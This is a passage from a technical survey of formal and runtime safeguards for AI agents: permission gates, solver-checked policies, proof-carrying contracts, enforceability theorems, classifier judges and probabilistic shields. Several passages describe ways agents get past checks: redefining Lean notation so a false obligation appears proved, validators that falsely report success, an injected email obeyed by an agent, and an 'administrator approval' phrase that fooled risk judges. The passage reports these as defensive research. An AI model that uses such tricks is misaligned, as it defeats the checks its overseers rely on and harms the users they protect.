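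Computer scientists call this kind of condition noninterference. It concerns pairs of runs, and Sistla and colleagues point out that a monitor such as Tether, which observes one run at a time, can't guarantee it precisely. Jiang and colleagues can prove it because their agent never sees unconfirmed text. Their approach requires somebody to confirm every untrusted item the agent needs to read.

Jiang and colleagues observed no successful attacks on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of attacks through memory, even when language models made the decisions at the gate. The theorems don't imply this result. They assume that whatever the gate accepts is trusted, so they still hold when planted text is wrongly confirmed and gets through. Jiang and colleagues also designed a way for users to share confirmed memories once enough people have endorsed them. Their Lean proofs don't cover this part, but they give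 written proofs and simulations for it.

### Permissions that the agent can use up

Suppose a developer lets an agent delete object B once and object A once, and lists the permissions in that order. For each request, the gate uses the first permission on the list that matches and still has a use left, so the agent can delete A and then B.

The developer now widens the first permission to cover either object. When the agent deletes A, the gate uses up the first permission. Only the second remains, and it covers only A, so the gate blocks the deletion of B. The change only added rights, but it broke a task that used to work. It also lets the agent delete A twice, which may be unsafe.

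*Agenra*, a policy language for agents with a gate written in Lean, uses an example to show that limited permissions need a different kind of check. Suppose an agent has two single-use permissions, one to delete A or B and the other to delete A or C. After deleting A, the agent may want to delete either B or C. Whichever permission the gate used for A, one of those two requests would fail, so a cleverer gate would not completely solve the problem.

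In Agenra, the state includes a counter for each permission, the label and origin of every value the agent has obtained, and any addresses it has looked up. The user and the application each provide a list of permissions, and every call must fit both. The gate updates the counters before the tool runs and never reverses the update. If the agent is allowed to send only one email and the mail server fails, the agent can't try again, because the first message might have gone out. LeanGuard follows the same rule when the outcome of a call is unknown.

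A reviewer can also approve one exact call. The gate uses up the approval before the tool runs and doesn't restore it if the call fails. The approval covers particular stored values as well as their content, so an agent that recomputes an identical summary has to ask again. *Agenra* includes a proof that every protected call that runs has used up a matching approval, and that no approval is used for more than one call.

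The more unusual theorem gives conditions under which a changed policy still allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed. The proof pairs the counters of the two policies and shows that whenever the old gate can count a call against a permission, the new gate can too, and that the counters still match afterwards. Raising a quota or adding a permission at the end of the list always meets these conditions. Swapping two neighbouring permissions meets them if no request fits both.

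The researchers wrote 51 policy changes and worked out, separately from the check, which ones preserved every task. The check accepted all 21 that did and none of the other 30. The 51 include all 24 possible orders of one four-item list, so they don't indicate how often real changes fail to preserve a task. The researchers also tested one real change, in which the app builder Dyad raised its quota of free messages from five to ten. The check accepted it, but the model omits Dyad's refunds for failed messages and the resetting of its quota over time.

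A change that preserves every old task may still be unsafe, so the developer has to check safety separately. For example, raising the limit on sending a report from one to two keeps every old task working but also lets the agent send the report twice. The theorems also assume that the gate handles one call at a time, a restriction that limits the PocketFlow proof too.

### Solver-checked policies in commercial products

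Cedar, Amazon's policy language, evaluates each request separately. A rule states who may do what to which resource, and Cedar refuses anything that no rule permits. Sistla and colleagues, who compare Tether with several commercial systems, describe two uses of formal methods in Cedar. First, an analysis tool, verified in Lean, turns policies into formulas for an SMT solver. Second, Cedar's developers wrote a Lean specification of the program that makes the decisions, and they test the running code against it on many inputs. These tests are good evidence that the code is correct, but they don't prove that it refines the specification.

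A typical question for the solver is whether a new policy allows anything the old one refused. The solver looks for a request *r* such that

New(*r*) ∧ ¬Old(*r*).

Suppose the old policy allowed refunds up to 50 and the new one also allows any refund to a premium customer. The solver can return an example of a request that only the new policy allows, such as a refund of 51 to a premium customer, and the developer can decide whether that was intended. If no such request exists, the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, uses the solver Z3 to make a similar comparison.

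These proofs are useful for fixed permissions, but they cover one request at a time. The widened deletion permission from *Agenra* breaks a task but still passes a request-by-request check, because the new policy covers every deletion the old one did. In the inventory example, a Cedar rule that allows the agent to upload the report still allows the upload after the agent has copied the inventory into the report.

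In August 2026 Amazon introduced Dogwood, which adds rules about past events to Cedar. A Dogwood rule can refuse an upload if an earlier event copied the inventory into the same file. But Dogwood keeps a log of events and no labels on files, so each rule has to describe a particular chain of copies. If there are *m* kinds of copying action, then covering chains of up to *k* copies takes

*m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ

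patterns. Two kinds of action and three copies already require 14, and a chain of four copies escapes them all. Dogwood's rules also look back only over a limited period, by default at most 24 hours. A broader rule could refuse to upload any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would block harmless reports too.

Sistla and colleagues have an interest in this comparison, since they propose Tether as the alternative. They couldn't run Dogwood on their benchmarks because its sandbox, Strands Box, has a restricted shell and doesn't support arbitrary programs. Their argument about copies follows from the design of the rule language, so anyone can check it, but it doesn't show how many real attacks Dogwood would miss. The difference may not matter for an agent that uses only a few well-defined tools and never handles files.

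## Requiring a proof with every action

In LeanGuard, Tether and Cedar, the gate itself determines whether a call may run. Somebody therefore has to write rules that the gate can evaluate when the agent makes a call, and then show that every call the rules permit is safe. The alternative is to make the agent prove that its call is safe, so the gate only has to check the proof.

### Proof-carrying code

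The idea is older than language models. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes a computer that receives machine code from a stranger. The owner publishes a safety policy, for example that the code may read only certain parts of memory. The stranger sends the code with a proof that it follows the policy, and the computer checks the proof before running the code for the first time.

The proof has to be about this particular code and this particular policy. The stranger who supplies the code and the computer that will run it therefore each compute the statement to be proved, which Necula calls the verification condition. A program works backwards through the instructions and collects what each one requires. For instance, an instruction that loads a value from address *r* + 8 adds the condition that the code may read that address. The stranger proves the resulting statement, and the computer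 checks that the proof establishes the statement it computed itself. If an attacker alters the code on the way, the old proof will usually fail, but if it still succeeds, the altered code is safe too.

In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) tried this on packet filters, small programs that run inside an operating system and pick out the network traffic an application needs. Checking each filter's proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filter then ran without further checks. The main practical difficulty was producing the proofs.

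Finding a proof is often much harder than checking one. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, but anyone can quickly check that 89 × 97 = 8,633. For some kinds of statement the gap is even wider, because no program can decide in every case whether the statement is true, yet a simple program can check any proof. Proof-carrying code requires the untrusted side to find the proof, so the other side only has to check it.

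Ciliberto and colleagues ask for a new proof with every call because an agent chooses each action after seeing the result of the previous one. A packet filter's code, by contrast, is fixed before it runs, so one proof can cover everything it will do.

### What the agent has to prove

In their framework, Proof-Carrying Contracts, two parties agree on a formal contract. It contains:

- clauses, which together form a condition *C*(*s*) that must hold at every moment while the contract is active;
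- tools, each with a model *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*) of the states *s′* that the system may pass through when the tool runs with input *i* from state *s*;
- a view, View(*s*), which is the part of the state that the agent can see;
- a control routine, which the system runs by itself between the agent's calls.

The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock and can affect anything outside it only by calling the contract's tools. It submits a proof with each call. The Airlock determines what the agent has to prove, checks the proof and runs the tool only if the proof is correct. If it isn't, the agent receives an error message, like one from a compiler, and can correct the proof or try something else.

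If the agent's view is *v*, the statement it has to prove is this:

For every active state *s* with View(*s*) = *v* and *C*(*s*), there is at least one *s′* with *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*), and every such *s′* satisfies *C*.

This is the agent-step obligation that an engineer proved once in the budget proof, for all the actions that *Allow* permitted. Here the agent proves it only for the action it wants to take, and nobody has to write *Allow*.

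The statement covers every state that matches the view because the agent may not know which one it is in. Suppose the agent may spend 2,000 euros in total, and its view shows only that it has spent between 1,000 and 1,100. It can prove that a payment of 900 is safe, because the total would be at most 2,000. But it can't prove that a payment of 950 is safe, even if it has spent exactly 1,000, because its view doesn't rule out 1,100.

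The statement covers every *s′* because the agent doesn't control how the world responds. A hotel may confirm a booking, refuse it or never reply, and the clauses have to hold in all three cases. As in the budget proof, they also have to hold while the call is running, which protects the parties even if the call never returns.

### Keeping the contract between calls

Prices move, bills grow and deadlines approach while the agent looks for a proof, so the Airlock runs the control routine repeatedly. Each time, the routine waits for a short period if the clauses are certain to hold throughout. Otherwise, it corrects the state or closes the contract.

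By the time the Airlock has checked a proof, the information the agent based it on may be out of date. A request therefore includes a window of *n* control steps, and the proof has to cover every state that the system could reach within them. A longer window gives the agent more time to find a proof but further limits which actions it can prove safe. In the earlier example of the rented computers, the bill could rise by up to 2 units a minute and had to stay at or below 90 to leave room for a shutdown. Suppose the bill is 80 and the agent wants to make a one-off purchase. If the purchase happens at once, it can cost up to 10 units. If the agent asks for a window of three one-minute steps, the bill may reach 86 first, so the agent can prove the purchase safe only if it costs at most 4.

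Before the contract starts, the Airlock also checks a certificate for the assumptions behind the guarantee. Part of the certificate must establish that the control routine can keep the clauses satisfied from every state that satisfies them. Somebody therefore has to find clauses that form an inductive invariant. For payments and documents, the obvious clause is usually enough. For a self-driving car, "the car has not crashed" can't serve as the clause, because no control routine can keep it true once the car is too close to a wall to stop. This weakens an argument that Ciliberto and colleagues make for the design, using the same example. They argue that their contracts need only a statement of what is unsafe, such as a crash, which is easy to give, and not an account of which actions could lead to one, which is hard to work out.

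### A trip for 2,000 euros

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the design with a family whose agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent. The contract has three clauses:

- The agent commits at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every hotel the agent books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

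The Airlock holds the passport and a separate 300 euros, which the agency receives if it completes the job. A language model with a fixed prompt rates the hotels.

The agency earns a commission from Hotel Belvedere, so its agent tries to book a room there for 260 euros, but nobody has rated the hotel yet. If the booking succeeded, the record would contain a hotel without the required rating, so the statement is false and no correct proof exists. The agent then asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the contract keeps the first answer.

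The agent then asks for a rating of Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and requests a room for the first night at 900 euros. A simplified version of this proof in Lean, which follows only one hotel and leaves out the passport, looks like this:

```lean
structure St where
  spent  : Nat     -- euros committed so far
  rating : Nat     -- recorded rating of the hotel, 0 if none
  booked : Bool    -- has the agent booked this hotel?
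```

abbrev C (s : St) : Prop :=
  s.spent ≤ 2000 ∧ (s.booked = true → 7 ≤ s.rating)

inductive Reply where
  | confirmed
  | refused

def book (price : Nat) (s : St) : Reply → St
  | .confirmed => { s with spent := s.spent + price, booked := true }
  | .refused   => s

-- Hotel Aurora: nothing spent, rated 8, not yet booked
example : ∀ r, C (book 900 ⟨0, 8, false⟩ r) := by
  intro r; cases r <;> decide
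```

The last line is the whole proof. It evaluates the clauses separately for each of the two possible replies. If the hotel refuses, nothing changes. If it confirms, the spending is 900, which is at most 2,000, and the rating is 8, which is at least 7. If the rating were 5, as Belvedere's is, Lean would reject the same proof, because the confirmation case would require 7 ≤ 5, which is false.

The next table follows the agent's main requests. All three clauses hold in every state in the second column.

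| Request | State before | State if the call succeeded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book Belvedere for 260 | Nothing spent, Belvedere unrated | 260 spent, an unrated hotel booked | refused |
| Book Aurora for 900 | Nothing spent, Aurora rated 8 | 900 spent, a hotel rated 8 booked | runs |
| Send the passport to an address given in an email | Nobody has received the passport | An unapproved recipient has the passport | refused |
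| Collect the 300 euros | Visa still pending | Agency paid for unfinished work | refused |
| Collect the 300 euros | Three nights booked, visa granted | Agency paid for finished work | runs |

The email in the third row was an attack, but the agent treated it as genuine. The Airlock didn't detect the attack or the agency's interest in Belvedere, but neither affects whether the statement is true.

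### Checking the right statement

The Airlock has to write the statement itself, because an agent could otherwise prove something true but irrelevant. Lean also lets users define new notation, so an agent could leave the obligation looking right but redefine its symbols to mean "true", then submit a valid proof of that. Ciliberto and colleagues report that agents have exploited notation this way in a system that accepted Lean proofs. Their remedy is to build the statement directly in the language of Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, where the agent's notation has no effect. The Airlock must also reject any proof that relies on an axiom the contract doesn't permit, and run exactly the call that the proof covers.

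*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) gives other examples of misleading success. Agents, mainly Claude Opus 5.5, built verified programs for checking the answers of automated solvers. One validator reported full success although its definitions allowed a false proof. Another program passed verification, but the part that printed its verdict could print the wrong one. The agents' own checks had passed in both cases, so the paper counts a check as evidence only if the agents can't influence it.

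A bug in the proof checker would also undermine the guarantee. One protection is to have several independent checkers examine the same proof and to run the call only if all accept it. The combination is then reliable as long as at least one checker is.

### Commitment and completion

Ciliberto and colleagues prove two main guarantees. One, the commitment guarantee, is that the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. They prove this again by induction over steps. The control routine starts the contract in a state that satisfies the clauses. Every later step is either a run of the control routine, which the certificate covers, or a call whose proof the Airlock has accepted.

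The completion guarantee concerns how the contract ends. A standard contract can end in at most one of three ways:

- It is void, because the conditions for starting it were not met.
- It is settled, which can happen only from a state in which the goal holds.
- It is terminated, because the control routine found an agreed reason to stop, such as a refused visa or the approach of the deadline.

The contract makes settlement depend on the goal by giving the payment tool a precondition. For the trip, the goal is that the agent has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa. If the agent proves this within the window, the Airlock may release the 300 euros without asking the family. This protects the agency from a client who refuses to pay for finished work, and the family from paying for unfinished work.

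The guarantees rest on different assumptions:

| Guarantee | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| The clauses hold in the state that the contract describes | The checker accepts only true statements. The tool models include every state the tools can reach. The control routine starts the contract safely and keeps it safe. The Airlock follows its specified procedure. |
| The contract ends only in an agreed way | All of the above. Only the settlement tool and the control routine can change the contract's status, and the settlement tool has the goal as its precondition. |
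| Both guarantees hold in the real world, for any agent | All of the above. The recorded state describes the world correctly, and the clauses and goal express what the parties want. The agent can act only through the Airlock. |

None of these assumptions requires the agent to be honest or competent. A repository contains the definitions and proofs in Lean 4, matches them to the results in the paper, and lists their assumptions. Lean can check that the theorems follow from the assumptions, but not that a hotel's booking system behaves like its model.

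If the contract has a deadline, completion guarantees only that either settlement or termination begins by then. The agent may never arrange the trip. It could also spend 1,900 euros on the first night, which would satisfy every clause but leave only 100 euros for the other two nights. The family would get its 300 euros back at the deadline, but the contract would not recover the 1,900. A careful client would add a clause that keeps enough money for the remaining nights.

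### The cost of finding proofs

Ciliberto and colleagues report no measurements of the overhead that proofs add, such as how long agents take to find them, how long the Airlock takes to check them, or how often an agent fails to find a proof for a safe call. They propose that an evaluation measure these things, along with the number of requests that expire and the effort of writing the contract. It should also count completed tasks, so that an Airlock that rejects everything doesn't get a perfect score.

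The proofs for the trip are one line each, and Lean's automation fills in most of the steps. Harder clauses would need longer proofs, which the agent could delegate to a separate program specialized in proving. The toolmaker can also prove facts in advance. If a payment tool comes with a proof that it never charges more than a stated maximum, every later proof about a budget can use that fact.

There is some evidence that language models can manage harder proofs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a system called Aria, in which a general coding agent writes proofs for Coq, another theorem prover, and tries again when Coq rejects them. Aria proved every lemma it was given, without help from a Coq expert, in tests that included a library of 318 theorems about regular languages. But those lemmas do not change while the agent works, whereas a proof for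 an Airlock has to be ready before its window closes. We therefore can't tell from these results how well an agent would do when the state keeps changing.

### Compared with a fixed policy

A fixed policy can keep the family within its budget by limiting each of the three nights to 600 euros, for a total of at most 1,800. But this policy also rejects a first night at 900 followed by two at 500, which would total 1,900 and still be within the budget. With Proof-Carrying Contracts, the agent can prove that each of these bookings is safe and make all three.

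Ciliberto and colleagues show that no safe gate with the same information can permit more than their obligation does. This is because a gate is safe only if every call it permits satisfies the clauses for every state the agent might be in and every outcome in the model, which is exactly what the obligation requires. The result is relative to the model and the view, like the result about the most permissive shield in finite models.

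A better fixed policy would remove the difference in this example. The rule "spending so far plus the new booking is at most 2,000" permits exactly the bookings that the budget clause permits, and a gate can evaluate it immediately. The travel contract therefore doesn't need proofs from the agent. Such proofs become useful when the exact rule is too complicated to write in advance, or when no program can decide it in every case. In the second case, any safe fixed policy must reject some safe calls.

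Requiring proofs has the opposite weakness. The Airlock refuses a safe call if the agent can't find a proof in time, even if a simple rule would have permitted it. The two approaches can work together. If somebody has already proved a policy safe, the agent can prove that any call the policy permits is safe by showing that the call satisfies the policy's rule and then applying the general proof. The agent needs to search for a new proof only when the policy would refuse the call.

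### Clauses that depend on a verdict

No formula can determine whether a hotel suits a family. For such questions, the parties appoint an expert, either a person or a language model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its recorded verdict as the truth. The proof therefore guarantees that every hotel the agent booked has a recorded rating of at least 7, not that the hotel suits a family. If the expert gave an 8 to a hotel with no hot water, booking it still complies with the contract.

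This creates an incentive to manipulate the expert. A hotel could write its description to get a higher rating from the model, or an agent could keep asking until it gets the answer it needs. Keeping the first verdict prevents simple repetition, but the contract reuses a rating only for the same hotel and the same evidence. Suppose the agent may submit new photographs, and each new set has a 10 per cent chance of getting a bad hotel a 7. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties specify which evidence the expert receives, limit repeated attempts and test the expert on misleading examples before they sign. The proof takes the verdict as given, so experiments are needed to measure how well these precautions work.

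A proof can also depend on a record that somebody else supplies, such as an approval. Two other systems use the language of proof-carrying code for evidence about such records. In *PCM* (2026), an agent that requests a $120 refund and claims that a manager approved it must attach cryptographic evidence that someone other than the agent recorded the approval. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) attaches approval receipts and records that let a reviewer replay what happened. This evidence can show that a manager approved the refund, but not that the refund will stay within the budget whatever the payment service does, which is the kind of statement an Airlock requires the agent to prove.

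## What can be enforced with certainty and what only with a probability

A gate can enforce a spending limit without exception, because the rule uses only numbers that the gate can add up. It can't enforce "never email private data to a stranger" with the same certainty, because something has to judge which data are private, and that judgement is sometimes wrong. Enforcement can also be uncertain when nobody knows what a tool will do, only how likely each outcome is. In both cases a proof can still show that the probability of harm stays below a limit, but it needs assumptions about data as well as software.

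### The rules a gate can enforce exactly

Schneider showed that a monitor that can only stop a program can enforce only safety properties. If a run violates a safety property, it has some finite beginning such that no continuation of it can satisfy the property. Such a beginning is called a bad prefix, and every other finite beginning is called a good prefix.

Mechanisms with more powers can enforce more properties. An edit automaton, which Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied in 2005, can hold an action back and release it later. For example, the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment is a liveness property, so it has no bad prefixes. An edit automaton enforces it by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives and then releasing both, so an unconfirmed payment never goes through.

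Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out what a gate in front of an agent's tools can enforce. The gate allows each action, blocks it or substitutes another before it happens. It can't store an action for later or undo it afterwards. Ray requires the gate to be sound and transparent. Soundness means that the actions the gate lets through never violate the policy, whatever the agent proposes. Transparency means that if everything the agent proposes complies with the policy, the gate changes nothing at any step.

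The theorem is that a gate can be sound and transparent for a policy exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate can recognise the policy's good prefixes. To do so, it must tell from the history, using the memory and facts it has, whether a sequence of actions is still good.

One direction of the proof shows how to build the gate. The gate records the actions so far and blocks any action that would turn a good prefix into a bad one. It is sound because a safety property can be violated only through a bad prefix. It never interferes with a compliant run, because every prefix of such a run is good.

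For the other direction, suppose a gate is sound and transparent for a policy that isn't a safety property. Then some infinite run, such as "pay, then never confirm", violates the policy but has no bad prefix. The agent proposes the actions of this run one at a time. Each action, together with those before it, could still be the start of a compliant run, which the gate would have to leave unchanged. Since the gate's decision can depend only on the actions so far, it allows each one. It therefore allows the whole forbidden run, which contradicts soundness.

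The gate must also be able to identify good prefixes, because a finite sequence of actions is good exactly when the gate, run on that sequence, allows every action.

The second direction holds only if soundness means that the complete run satisfies the policy. Ray's formal definition requires only that the run have no bad prefix, and the run "pay, then never confirm" has none. The definition must be strengthened for the theorem to hold as stated.

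Allowing a gate to make random choices or substitute actions does not enlarge the class of policies it can enforce. A designer can often change the rule to a safety property instead, such as "no payment without an earlier confirmation", which is the form LeanGuard's rules take. The theorem also assumes that a blocked action has no effect on the outside world. This assumption suits payments and email but not a moving car, which also needs a fallback action.

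### Three rules for an assistant

Ray uses the example of an assistant that sends email and transfers money under three rules:

| Rule | What the gate has to know | How it finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Never email private data to a recipient who isn't on the approved list | Whether the recipient is on the list, and whether the message contains private data | It can look up the recipient, but the content needs a judgement |
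| Never transfer more than a fixed amount to any recipient in one day | The total for each recipient and day | Addition, with dates from a trusted clock |
| Send nothing after the user has revoked access | Whether the user has revoked access | One stored yes or no |

All three rules are safety properties. If a component always recognised private data correctly, the gate could enforce the first rule as strictly as the other two. The theorem takes the component's output as given, so the only uncertainty is whether the component recognises private data correctly.

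A designer can sometimes avoid the judgement. The gate could refuse all email to unapproved recipients, or use labels like Tether's to refuse anything derived from a confidential file, whatever the text looks like. Both rules are exact, but they block some harmless messages, and labels protect only data that somebody has labelled.

### Checking whether a rule can ever apply

A rule that never blocks anything probably contains a mistake, so developers would like a tool that finds such rules before the agent runs. Ray proves that no tool can do this for every rule language. Rules that can raise and lower two counters and test whether a counter is zero can simulate any computer program. A developer could then write a rule that blocks an action only after the simulated program finishes. A tool that could always tell whether such a rule will ever apply would solve the halting problem, which is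 to determine whether any given program finishes. Turing proved that this is impossible.

The gate can still enforce such a rule, because at each step it only has to update two counters and check the result. However, the developer can no longer analyse every possible set of rules in advance.

Daily caps belong to a smaller language that a tool can analyse fully. In this language, counters only go up, each recipient has separate counters, and a rule may compare a counter with a fixed number but not with another counter. If the cap is 500, all totals above 500 are equivalent, so the tool has to consider only the totals from 0 to 500 and a single "over the cap" value. It can also ignore all recipients but one, because if a series of transfers breaks the cap, the transfers to a single recipient are enough to break it. The remaining problem is in PSPACE, so the memory it needs grows at most polynomially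 with the length of the rules, although the analysis may take a long time.

The ban on comparing counters is necessary because the difference between two rising counters can go up and down, so allowing comparisons would bring back the undecidable case. A cap that credits refunds also falls outside this language, since a refund lowers the total. Ray's method doesn't apply to such a cap, though that alone doesn't make the cap impossible to analyse.

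### When a classifier has to judge

To enforce the rule about private data, the gate needs a judge, usually a language model, that gives each proposed action a risk score. The gate blocks actions that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses (violations the gate lets through) but increases false blocks (harmless actions it stops).

The information available about an action sets the lowest possible rate of false blocks for each rate of misses. This limit follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. No threshold or combination of judges can do better with the same information, and most judges do worse. Additional information can help if the judge can use it. Ray tested judges on 123 pairs of actions that differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or a tool's output. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version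 the higher risk score in 96.7 per cent of the pairs, with ties counted as half. A judge with 3 billion parameters did so in 56.1 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

A low miss rate can still lead to frequent harm if the agent tries often. If the judge misses each violation independently with probability β, the chance that at least one of *H* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − β)ᴴ.

If a check misses 5 per cent of violations, an agent that makes 20 independent attempts has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one past it. An exact rule, such as a budget limit, blocks every attempt, however many the agent makes.

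To certify that the risk of missing a violation during a run of *H* steps is at most δ, a developer can test the judge on known violations and choose a threshold that keeps the expected miss rate at or below δ/*H*. The miss probabilities for the individual steps then add up to at most δ. This requires no assumption about how the judge's scores are distributed, but the test violations must be representative of those the agent will attempt.

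Certifying a low miss rate can require blocking most harmless instructions, or even all of them. Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Of these instructions, 35 were attack goals. For a single step and a certified miss rate of 5 per cent, every judge had to block everything because the sample was too small. Each calibration used about half of the 35 attack goals, and the method counts one extra miss as a precaution, so even a judge that caught 18 out of 18 could be certified only for a miss rate of 1/19, or 5.3 per cent. At a target of 10 per cent, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1 per cent of the attack goals but blocked 78 per cent of the harmless instructions.

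An attacker can also make violations look different from those in the test. Ray added a 16-token phrase about an administrator's prior approval to the text that the judges read. With the threshold fixed, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. If an attack can raise the miss rate by at most η at each step, the certified risk rises from δ to δ + *H*η. But nobody can reliably measure the largest possible η for a language model, and Ray's experiment gives only a lower bound.

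### Blocking changes what the agent does next

A test on recorded actions can't predict how well the gate will work in use, because an agent reacts when the gate blocks it. Ray proves this with two systems that behave identically as long as nothing stops them, so they look the same in recordings made without a gate. When the gate blocks their first action, one system ends the run, while the other proposes a new violation and needs far more supervision.

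Ray then ran an agent for 949 tasks under each of three conditions:

| Gate | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 (4.7%) | none | 25.4% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 4 (0.4%) | 78% | 18.0% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 30 (3.2%) | 12% | 24.3% |

The smaller judge prevented most attacks mainly by blocking most calls. The larger judge interfered much less, but its effect on attacks wasn't statistically significant.

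In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, the smaller judge prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without a gate, but 5 others succeeded only with the gate. For the larger judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray treats the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changes the agent's course. If the agent chooses partly at random, some of them could be due to chance, since two runs of the same task would differ even without a gate.

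Each new proposal gives a fallible judge another chance to miss a violation. Exact rules don't have this problem, because their proofs cover every sequence of proposals.

### What Vassilev proved about guardrails

In May 2026 *IEEE Security & Privacy* published a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts. The proof is by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, the US standards agency, which announced it in June. The result might seem to rule out the guarantees in the earlier proofs.

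Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers a checker that accepts a statement about prompts only if there is a proof of it that the checker can verify. He shows that for every checker, some true statement has no such proof. His example is a statement about a prohibited prompt *x* and a number *n*:

"Every algorithm that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits."

Only finitely many programs have up to *n* bits, and each outputs at most one prompt. Infinitely many prompts are prohibited, so the statement is true of some of them. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of it for at least one prompt. A search program could then go through all pairs of prompts and proofs and print the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. This program needs only a fixed amount of code and about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, so for large *n* it is shorter than *n* bits. But it prints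 a prompt that, according to the proof, no program of up to *n* bits can print. This is a contradiction, so for large *n* the checker can't verify a proof for any prompt.

The argument adapts Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem and shows that the checker is incomplete. It doesn't establish Vassilev's further conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statement concerns the length of programs that print a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without determining that length. The proof even takes *x* from the set of prompts that the policy already blocks. A filter that blocks every prompt would be useless in practice, but it is a counterexample to Vassilev's conclusion.

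There are better reasons to believe that useful prompt filters will keep failing. People can disguise a harmful request in endless ways, and Vassilev cites experiments in which attacks on agents succeeded almost every time. This is a serious problem for the rule about private data, which requires a judge to interpret text.

Vassilev's result does not extend to proofs about typed actions, although its list of guardrails also includes approval workflows and policy engines, which can gate actions. Such proofs contain no claims about prompts. The budget proof, for instance, holds whatever payment a prompt makes the model request. This approach fits NIST's advice to limit the damage when an attack succeeds, as well as to search for new attacks and update the guardrails.

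### Judging programs instead of actions

Other impossibility results concern gates that have to judge whole programs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) takes the halting argument that ruled out a perfect checker for shell scripts and applies it to whole agents. No algorithm can predict in every case whether an agent will run a dangerous program, or recognise every program that behaves like a given dangerous one.

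*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers greater than 2 in order and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody knows whether it is. More generally, a gate can confirm that a program is unsafe by running it until it does something forbidden, but no sound set of checkable rules can certify every safe program. For example, a program could search for its own safety certificate and do something forbidden only if it found one. Sound rules can't certify this program, because it would then find the certificate and be unsafe, so it searches forever and is safe.

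A time limit makes the question decidable, but answering it can still take a long time. A program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so a checker that is always right must spend about as much time on some programs as it would take to run them to the limit.

None of this affects a gate on typed actions. Pérez-Acle points out that a runtime monitor lets the program run and intercepts the forbidden operation if the program attempts it. The monitor can do this for the Goldbach program, however long the search runs, without determining whether the conjecture is true. Franco and Gershenson's title is therefore too broad. Their results apply to agents that may submit arbitrary programs, and to definitions of danger that depend on what a program computes.

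### Shields for uncertain outcomes

An exact rule about actions can still leave the result uncertain. The car on a short road in the earlier example couldn't move at all if safety had to be certain and its brakes might fail at any step. A probabilistic shield lets the car move if failures are rare enough.

Such a shield uses a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) builds on a method by Jansen and colleagues. For each action, the shield calculates the lowest possible probability of a violation within the next *k* steps if the agent takes it. The shield blocks the action if this risk exceeds that of the safest action by more than a set amount. The safest action therefore always remains available, even when every action is dangerous.

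Suppose the car either stands still or moves one position per step, and its brakes fail once in a hundred attempts. If it is moving at position 5, the last one on the road, it has a 1 per cent risk of leaving the road even if it brakes. If it brakes while moving at position 4, it leaves the road only if the brakes fail twice, a risk of 1 in 10,000. Driving on to position 5 raises the risk to 1 per cent. A shield that tolerates 0.1 percentage points of extra risk blocks driving on at position 4, and one that tolerates 1 percentage point permits it.

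The shield's assessment also depends on *k*, the number of steps it checks ahead. With *k* = 1, it would not classify driving on from position 4 as dangerous, because the car would still be on the road one step later. Könighofer and colleagues warn that if *k* is too small, an agent can reach a state where every action is risky. A large *k* takes longer to compute. Their shield calculates while the agent is between decisions, as in the example of a robot crossing a factory floor in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020). If the calculation isn't finished in time, the robot has to be able to wait.

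These risks are correct only if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, which an untrusted agent may not do. With the more tolerant shield, driving on from position 3 appears to carry a risk of only 1 in 10,000, because the car could brake at position 4. If the agent drives on again at position 4, the risk rises to 1 per cent. In a longer task, an agent that takes a new 1 per cent risk at each of 100 steps has a 63 per cent chance of causing harm.

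### Planning for the worst controller

To get a limit that holds for every agent, one can calculate the risk under the worst permitted choices. Let *D*(*s*) be the actions that the shield permits in state *s*, and let *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) be the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s′*. Let *V*ₖ(*s*) be the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state within *k* steps. *V*₀ is 1 in unsafe states and 0 in all others. For *k* ≥ 1, *V*ₖ stays 1 in unsafe states, and in the others

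*V*ₖ(*s*) = max over *a* in *D*(*s*) of Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*ₖ₋₁(*s′*).

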